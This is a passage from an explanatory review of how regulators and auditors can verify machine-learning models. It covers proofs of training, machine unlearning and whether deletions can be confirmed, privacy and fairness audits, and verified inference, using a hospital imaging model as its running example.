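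Su and colleagues tested OVIG against five kinds of cheating on language, image and diffusion models, and none succeeded. OVIG detected every case of skipped data, outdated gradients, reduced numerical precision and altered inputs. The fifth attack passed the check by keeping its changes small, but they were then too small to change the model's behaviour as intended. The same attack defeated both proof-of-learning and the memorisation test of Choi and colleagues in at least one setting. OVIG adds 14.3% to the computation, excluding a one-time calibration, and it wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of intervals of honest training. Saving evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage by a factor of 1,996.

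However, OVIG depends on most of the committee being honest, and it does not keep the data private in a dispute. The hospital might accept relying on the committee's honesty if a regulator appointed its members. The loss of privacy would be harder to accept, since the committee would need patients' scans to repeat the training.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secret data behind it. Here the statement could be that a specific training algorithm, run on a committed dataset, produced a committed set of weights. An honest builder can always convince the verifier, while a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of doing so. The verifier never sees the scans or the weights and does not have to guess how much noise to allow.

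The obstacle is the amount of computation, because the builder has to turn every calculation in every training step into algebra that the proof can cover. According to Deng and colleagues, the Kaizen system takes about 15 minutes to prove one step for a network with 10 million parameters, using batches of 16 examples, and needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory. At that speed, a proof of 78,000 steps would take more than two years.

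Proofs of fine-tuning take less computation because the builder trains only a small set of added parameters. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, so a run of 1,000 steps would take roughly five to nine hours.

In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) still consider it impractical to prove the full training of a large language model, and instead prove the finished model's score on test texts. The builder commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so it cannot tune the model to them. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, regardless of how long the training had lasted. Such a proof can establish that a model performs as advertised, but not which data or algorithm produced it.

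### Patching a model and deleting data

Owners also need to change models after release. An engineer can often fix ordinary software by correcting a faulty line or restoring a backup. A trained model has no such line, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that the backup's weights may contain the same fault. An owner can add a behaviour by fine-tuning the model on new examples, but this may make it worse at what it could already do. Removing something the model has learned requires machine unlearning, which aims to produce the model that training would have given without certain records. An owner may need to do this because a patient withdraws consent under a law such as the EU's GDPR, or because the owner discovers that someone poisoned part of the dataset.

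The simplest method is to delete the data and retrain the model from scratch. This removes the data's influence completely, but few owners have the resources to do it for every deletion request.

SISA, short for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated", reduces the computation needed for retraining. The owner splits the data into shards, trains one network on each and combines their predictions. Each record influences only one network, so only that network needs retraining when the record is deleted. With ten equal shards, deleting one scan means retraining on a tenth of the data. The reduction is smaller when requests arrive together. Ten random deletions affect 10 × (1 − 0.9^10), or about 6.5, shards on average, and thirty affect about 9.6. A hospital could process requests in batches, but patients would then wait longer for deletion.

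Approximate methods adjust the existing weights instead. One of them, amnesiac machine learning, saves how much each batch changed the weights during training. When a deletion request arrives, the model's owner subtracts the changes made by the batches that contained the record. This is fast but incomplete, because the record also influenced every later training step, and that influence stays in the model.

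A model with strong differential privacy may need no change, if its owner can accept the lower accuracy. Chandrasekaran and colleagues leave regulators to decide how complete a deletion must be. They suggest that preventing privacy leaks might be enough when a patient withdraws consent, whereas poisoned data might require full retraining.

### Whether an auditor can confirm a deletion

The survey gives an optimistic account of checking deletions from inside a company. With SISA, according to the paper, an auditor can review the deletion code and "only needs to check" that the model trains without the record. Outsiders who can only query the model have a harder task, because membership inference produces many false positives.

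A month later, three of the survey's authors published a result that weakens this claim. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that nearly the same training log can arise with or without the deleted record. A training step uses only the average gradient of a batch, and different batches can have almost the same average. If single-example gradients have total variance σ² around a mean μ, the average g of a batch of b examples satisfies

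Pr(‖g − μ‖ ≥ e) ≤ σ² / (b · e²)

for any distance e. Doubling the batch size halves this bound, so large batches tend to produce very similar updates.

An owner who wants to avoid retraining can therefore replace each batch in the old log that contained the record with a substitute that has nearly the same effect, leaving the weights unchanged. On handwritten digits, with batches of 1,000 images, the substitutes reproduced the logged weights to within about one part in a million. The error stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when the substitutes came from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset.

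Faking a deletion is easier than forging a training log to claim a stolen model. The thief has only the final weights and must invent the whole training history, while the owner already has a real log and needs to alter only a few entries.

The weights therefore cannot show whether a model has unlearned a record, because the same weights could come from either dataset. A log of checkpoints and batches cannot show this either. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning has to be defined as a procedure, and that the owner must give auditable evidence of carrying it out. The survey's remark about code review is correct but limited. An auditor who reads SISA's code can confirm that it would retrain the right network without the scan, but not that the hospital ran the code or that the model now answering queries is the one the code produced.

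Some of the newer training checks could help close this gap. If the seed depends on the dataset, as Choi and colleagues propose, deleting one scan changes the required order of all the batches, so an old log with a few substitutions no longer matches that order. A hospital that really did retrain but secretly kept the scan would probably still pass, because the checks are weak at detecting changes to single records. A zero-knowledge proof of the retraining could rule that out too, but with the drawbacks described above.

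Other researchers look for evidence of deletion in the model itself. According to *SMS* (2025), earlier verification methods do not work for approximate unlearning or for genuine samples. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) shows that a provider can easily deceive tests that check only a model's answers. Its attack changed the answers to satisfy the verifier but left the model's internal representations as they were, and succeeded about 97% of the time. The paper proposes comparing those representations before and after the deletion. This gave the right verdict in 98.9% of cases in one group of experiments and 94.9% in the other, and rejected more than 99% of the deceptive models. The verifier needs access to the internals of both models, so this is a tool for internal audits. It can expose a provider who changed nothing, but a visible change does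 not prove that the record's influence is gone.

### Deletion from language models

The problem is harder for large language models because the most reliable methods are impractical for them. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes exact unlearning of these models as computationally infeasible and the overhead of SISA as prohibitive. That leaves approximate methods, whose results are the hardest to verify.

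*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) tested eleven such methods, partly on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors. It assessed whether each method forgot the chosen data, preserved the model's other knowledge, hid the deletion from attackers and gave the provider evidence to show the user. None met all four criteria. Eight produced usable evidence, but only one preserved the model's other knowledge well enough, and that one exposed the deletion to attackers.

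The evidence is a comparison between the original model and the edited one. For each word or word fragment in an answer, the provider computes

gap = log p_original − log p_edited,

where p is the probability the model gives to that fragment, and then averages over the answer. The average should be large for deleted data and near zero for everything else. But a difference that is visible from outside tells an attacker that the model once contained the record and that somebody asked for its removal.

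Tiwary and colleagues propose a two-stage fix. Where the gap is too small, the first stage trains the model further to widen it towards a target of 6, at which the edited model assigns a typical fragment of the deleted text about 1/400 of the probability the original did. The second stage hides the gap from users. The original model drafts each answer, and the system rejects any draft with a large gap and tries again with the offending words blocked. With both stages, every method matched the evidence and resistance to attackers of a model retrained without the data, though they still fell short in preserving other knowledge.

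The weakness of this method as a way to delete data is that the provider keeps the original model, with everything it learned from the deleted records, and uses it to draft every answer. The provider also calculates the evidence itself. If unlearning is a matter of procedure, as Thudi and colleagues argue, this method filters the model's output about a person without removing that person's data from the system.

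### Retiring a model

Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest retiring a model when so many people withdraw their data that the rest cannot support a good one. Ethical objections to a dataset may be another reason to retire it and the models trained on it. They devote one paragraph to retirement and expect regulators to develop frameworks that encourage it, but they propose no technical way to confirm that a model has been retired. An auditor could check that a hospital had switched off its service, but could not similarly confirm that nobody had kept a copy of the weights.

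## Tracing failures and auditing privacy and fairness claims

Training records help an auditor check how a builder made a model. If the model misreads a scan or leaks a patient's record once it is in use, someone also has to work out who is responsible. Chandrasekaran and colleagues distinguish accountability, the responsibility principals bear for how the system behaves, from attribution, the process of finding out who was responsible for a failure. The model's owner may be responsible, but so may a customer who tries to steal the model or submits an adversarial example.

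### Seven kinds of failure

Attributing a failure to a principal starts with detecting the failure. The table lists the seven kinds of failure that Chandrasekaran and colleagues review, the evidence used to detect each one, and the principal that a detection would most naturally point to.

| Failure | Evidence | Who it may implicate |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers | Inputs unlike the training data, on which the model is unsure | The user who sent the input |
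| Concept drift | A rising error rate, or a change in the incoming data | The data collector |
| Poisoned data | Anomalous training examples, or odd activity inside the network | The data collector or a contributor |
| Adversarial examples | Statistical differences from legitimate inputs | The user who sent the input |
| Model extraction | Unusual distances between a customer's queries | The customer |
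| Privacy attacks | None known in 2021 | Nobody |
| Synthetic content | Traces of the generation process, such as patterns in an image's frequency spectrum | The generating model's owner or user |

Some of these detectors work only against careless attackers. By 2021 researchers had tested only a small fraction of adversarial-example detectors against attackers who adapt to them. The extraction detector fails if the attacker sends public data that resemble normal inputs. Generative models can produce almost any content, so even an obviously fake image is hard to trace to one model.

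Detecting a failure does not by itself identify its cause. Suppose an outlier detector flags a chest X-ray at the hospital. A doctor may have uploaded the wrong kind of image, the hospital may have bought a new scanner, or the data collector may have left children out of the training set. The detector raises the same alarm in each case, even though a different party is responsible. To tell these cases apart, the hospital needs records of where the scan came from and what the training set contained.

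### Membership inference in progress

An attacker can test whether a patient's scan was in the training set by submitting the scan and looking at the answer. Because such queries look like a doctor's normal use, Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no method that could detect membership inference while it was happening, and they called for research on the problem.

For trained models, the gap still appears to be open, and newer attacks leave less to notice. Earlier attacks that use only the model's final label needed about 6,000 queries to test whether one record was in the training set. *OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) needs only one. Training examples tend to resist adversarial changes, so the attack alters the record using other models and submits the altered version once. If the target model still gives the right label, the record was probably in the training set.

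There has been more progress on systems that look up documents in a private database before a language model answers. Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks*, developed a detector called Mirabel, which measures how similar each query is to every document. If the scores for n documents have mean μ and standard deviation σ, Mirabel expects the highest score to be near

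μ + σ√(2 ln n).

With 10,000 documents, the expected highest score is about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean. An attacker's query about one patient's record will usually match that record much more closely. When the highest score passes a threshold somewhat above the expected value, Mirabel hides the matching document, so the system answers as if it were not there.

A later attack gets around this by asking a few natural-sounding questions and inferring from the system's answers whether a document is present. According to *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026), a detector based on GPT-4 caught only about 6% of these questions. Mirabel caught more, but with false alarm rates as high as 88%.

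### Audits and logs

Auditing can find failures that nobody anticipated. In computer security, an audit is a formal examination that reconstructs a chain of events and identifies the people involved. Chandrasekaran and colleagues extend the term to checking a model's claimed properties, such as fairness. They call an audit internal if the model's owner does it and external if an independent party does. An internal auditor can read the code, weights and logs, while an external one may only be able to query the model.

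This distinction combines independence with access, but an auditor can have one without the other. A regulator with the legal power to demand the hospital's logs would be independent and still see inside the system. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe regulators as having full access during internal audits, which doesn't fit their own definition.

If a model missed a case of pneumonia, a useful log would show an auditor which version of the model was running, which scan it received, whose login sent the scan and whether the model's error rate had been rising. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically. But Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue that a model is harder to log than ordinary software, because its behaviour depends on data, outside events and randomness, and because each stage of its life calls for different records. The logs can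 also become very large. Saving the weights every 12 steps in the CIFAR10 training run described earlier would leave 6,500 copies of the network.

Logs can also leak the data they record. The hospital would have to remove patients' details from the logs before an auditor read them, and keep doing so as new entries arrived. If it used machine learning to analyse the logs, an attacker could try to fool both the model and the log analysis at once. An external auditor also has to trust the owner to keep honest logs. A timestamped commitment would stop the hospital from rewriting an entry later, but not from writing a false one initially.

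### Testing a differential privacy claim

A company that trains with DP-SGD can calculate the privacy budget ε from the training settings. This is an upper limit on leakage, and it holds only if the code does what the proof assumes. An audit gives a lower limit by attacking the model.

The calculation follows from the definition of differential privacy. Take S to be the set of outcomes for which a membership test answers "member". If the record was in the training data, the probability of S is the test's true positive rate, TPR. If it was not, the probability is the false positive rate, FPR. The definition then requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, so

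ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

Suppose a test recognises 20% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members, and δ is negligible. Then ε is at least ln 20, or about 3.0. This refutes a claim of ε = 1, which would limit a test with that false positive rate to recognising 2.7% of members. A claim of ε = 8 could still be false, because a better test might reveal more leakage.

The two rates are estimates, and sampling error can greatly change the ε they imply. In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) audited CIFAR10 models with a proven ε of 4, using an attacker who could only query them. The attack had a true positive rate of 1.7% and a false positive rate of 0.2%, which imply an ε of about 2.1. But with 1,000 trials, the actual false positive rate could have been several times higher, so the auditors could establish only that ε was at least 0.31. Even if the attack had succeeded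 in all 1,000 trials, they could not have established a lower bound above 5.60.

They then gave the attacker more power. The strongest attacker controlled the whole dataset, manipulated the gradients during training and saw every intermediate model. The resulting lower limit on privacy loss matched the proven upper limit, so no proof can give DP-SGD a better guarantee without assuming a weaker attacker. The result is discouraging for an external auditor, since a low estimate of privacy loss from queries alone may reflect a weak attack rather than a private model.

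#### Audits with one training run

These experiments used 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, far too much to repeat for a large model. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, test many records at once instead. The auditor prepares a set of extra examples, called canaries, and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor guesses the outcomes of the coin flips, and may skip the doubtful ones. If δ is zero, each guess is right with probability at most

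e^ε / (e^ε + 1),

which is 73% for ε = 1. If the auditor got 90 out of 100 guesses right, a claim of ε = 1 would be hard to defend, since the probability of doing so well would be below 1 in 5,000. On CIFAR10, Steinke and colleagues established an ε of at least 1.8 for a model with a proven limit of 4. Their auditor could see every intermediate model.

*Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later narrowed the gap by improving the statistics for audits that keep only the most confident guesses. It reports tight limits for several standard privacy mechanisms, including the combination of random sampling and noise that DP-SGD uses.

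*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) audits privacy without yes-or-no guesses. At each training step, the auditor measures how far the noisy gradient points in the direction of each canary, then adds up each canary's measurements over the run. The sums are close to normally distributed, with a higher mean for canaries that were in the training data. The auditor fits one bell curve to the sums for included canaries and another to those for excluded ones, and calculates ε from how well the curves separate.

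They compared this method with the methods of Steinke and colleagues and of Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri (2025) on a CIFAR10 model with a claimed ε of 8. They also planted three programming errors, modelled on documented ones, that raised the true ε. An audit exposes an error when its lower bound on ε exceeds 8.

| Implementation | True ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
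|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the clipping limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many training steps as planned | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Twice the planned sampling rate | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

The new method caught all three errors, and the oldest caught none. But the new method depends on the normal approximation, which the other two don't need, and it requires access to the gradients at every step. The owner would therefore have to run the audit or give the regulator access to the training process.

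Auditing language models requires different canaries. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) generates them with a language model whose settings are adjusted to produce unusual but readable text. The paper also audits synthetic data, which companies sometimes release instead of a model trained on private records. The auditor trains a second model on the synthetic text and tests it for signs of the original canaries. This can detect faint influences spread across many documents, even if none repeats a canary.

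#### What regulators can check alone

A regulator may have to audit a model after its release, when it is too late to insert canaries. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, point out that regulators currently depend on the cooperation of model providers. Their method compares records known to be in the training data with records known not to be, but the two groups may also differ for other reasons. If the members are books from before 2020 and the non-members are books from after 2023, a test can separate them by vocabulary alone. The auditor therefore estimates how well a record's own features predict membership and discounts that part of the test's success. The method gave informative lower limits for an image classifier and a small language model, but it loses power when the groups have little in common.

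Low audit results have also become harder to interpret. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, added a filter to DP-SGD that removes suspicious examples during training. In audits that planted unusual images, called canaries, and examined only the final model, the measured ε fell to almost zero with little loss of accuracy, while the proven ε stayed the same. Modi and colleagues say that either the filtered models are more private than the theory can show, or current audits miss some leakage. The filter may simply be good at removing canaries, since auditors choose ones that stand out. Until researchers settle the question, a regulator should not accept a low measured ε in place of a proven one.

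### Proving fairness and privacy without revealing the model

Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn that a model's owner can also mislead a fairness auditor, for instance by presenting a simple stand-in model that looks fairer than the real one. A zero-knowledge proof makes this harder. The owner publishes commitments to the model and to a set of test records, then turns the fairness calculation into equations covering the model's prediction for each record, the share of positive predictions in each group and the difference between those shares. The proof shows that the committed values satisfy the equations. The auditor learns that the difference is below, say, 10 percentage points, without seeing the model's weights or the records.

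Papernot co-wrote an early system of this kind, Confidential-PROFITT (2023), for decision trees, which classify a record by asking a series of simple questions. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes how it works. A training algorithm builds a tree that favours fairness, and the owner then proves that the paths of the training records through the finished tree meet a fairness limit. The limit can apply to demographic parity or to equalised odds, which compares error rates between groups. The owner doesn't have to prove each training step, which keeps the computation small. A proof takes less than two minutes, according to the survey *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023).

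Neural networks require more computation. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) produces fairness certificates for fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calculates limits on unfairness from properties of the weights, such as how much each layer can magnify a difference between inputs. This is much faster than proving the model's predictions one at a time. The proof took 343 seconds for a network with 47 million parameters.

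A privacy claim is harder to prove because differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, so the proof has to cover the training. Confidential-DPproof (2024) does this for DP-SGD. The owner can show that it trained on a private dataset with the promised guarantee, without revealing the data or the model, as *PAC to the Future* (2026) explains. The Confidential-DPproof paper reports a time of about 100 hours for a CIFAR10 model with 91% accuracy. The owner and auditor also have to exchange a lot of data during the proof, according to *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (2024). But unlike an audit, this proof can confirm a claim of ε = 8 as well as refute one.

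#### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof about committed data doesn't verify where the data came from. Suppose the hospital's model flags 300 of 1,000 patients in one group and 150 of 1,000 in another, a gap of 15 points. Before committing to the records, the hospital drops 100 of the flagged patients from the first group. The model now flags 200 of 900, or 22%, and the gap falls to 7 points. The hospital can validly prove that it meets a 10-point limit, although the model hasn't changed. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* notes that Confidential-PROFITT relies on the owner to commit to its data honestly, and suggests using records that the auditor has sampled instead. The owner should commit to the model before seeing those records, as in zkLLMPoT.

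Cryptography cannot determine which measure of fairness a regulator should use. A privacy proof similarly depends on what counts as one person's data. If the guarantee is an ε of 1 per scan, a patient with five scans in the dataset could have an ε of up to 5.

Even with good data and the right measure, the hospital could prove that one model is fair and then use another.

### Checking that the audited model is the one in use

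Verified inference addresses this substitution by having the service send, with each prediction, a proof that a particular model produced it from the user's input. Chandrasekaran and colleagues discuss it mainly as a protection for customers, since a provider might advertise an expensive model and run a cheaper one. General methods for verifying outsourced computation were too slow for neural networks, but they cite SafetyNets, by Ghodsi and colleagues, as a system that made such proofs efficient enough. A valid proof shows that the service ran the model correctly, but the diagnosis may still be wrong.

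Later systems extend this to deeper networks and can keep the weights secret. For example, Zator (2023), which *ExpProof* (2025) cites, is a project to verify the output of a 512-layer network using recursive proofs. Each new proof also confirms that the previous one was valid, so the user has to check only the last.

To connect the audit with daily use, all the proofs have to refer to the same commitment. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) formally defines both kinds of proof, and the verifier checks a training proof against a commitment to the data, the randomness and the model. If the hospital's fairness proof and its proofs of individual predictions also use that commitment, a patient can know that the diagnosis came from the audited model.

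The hospital might not need to prove every prediction. It could commit to each one as it makes it, and the regulator could later demand proofs for a random sample. If the hospital had used a different model for 5% of its patients, 100 random checks would have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of detecting it. They would probably miss a substitution for a single patient.
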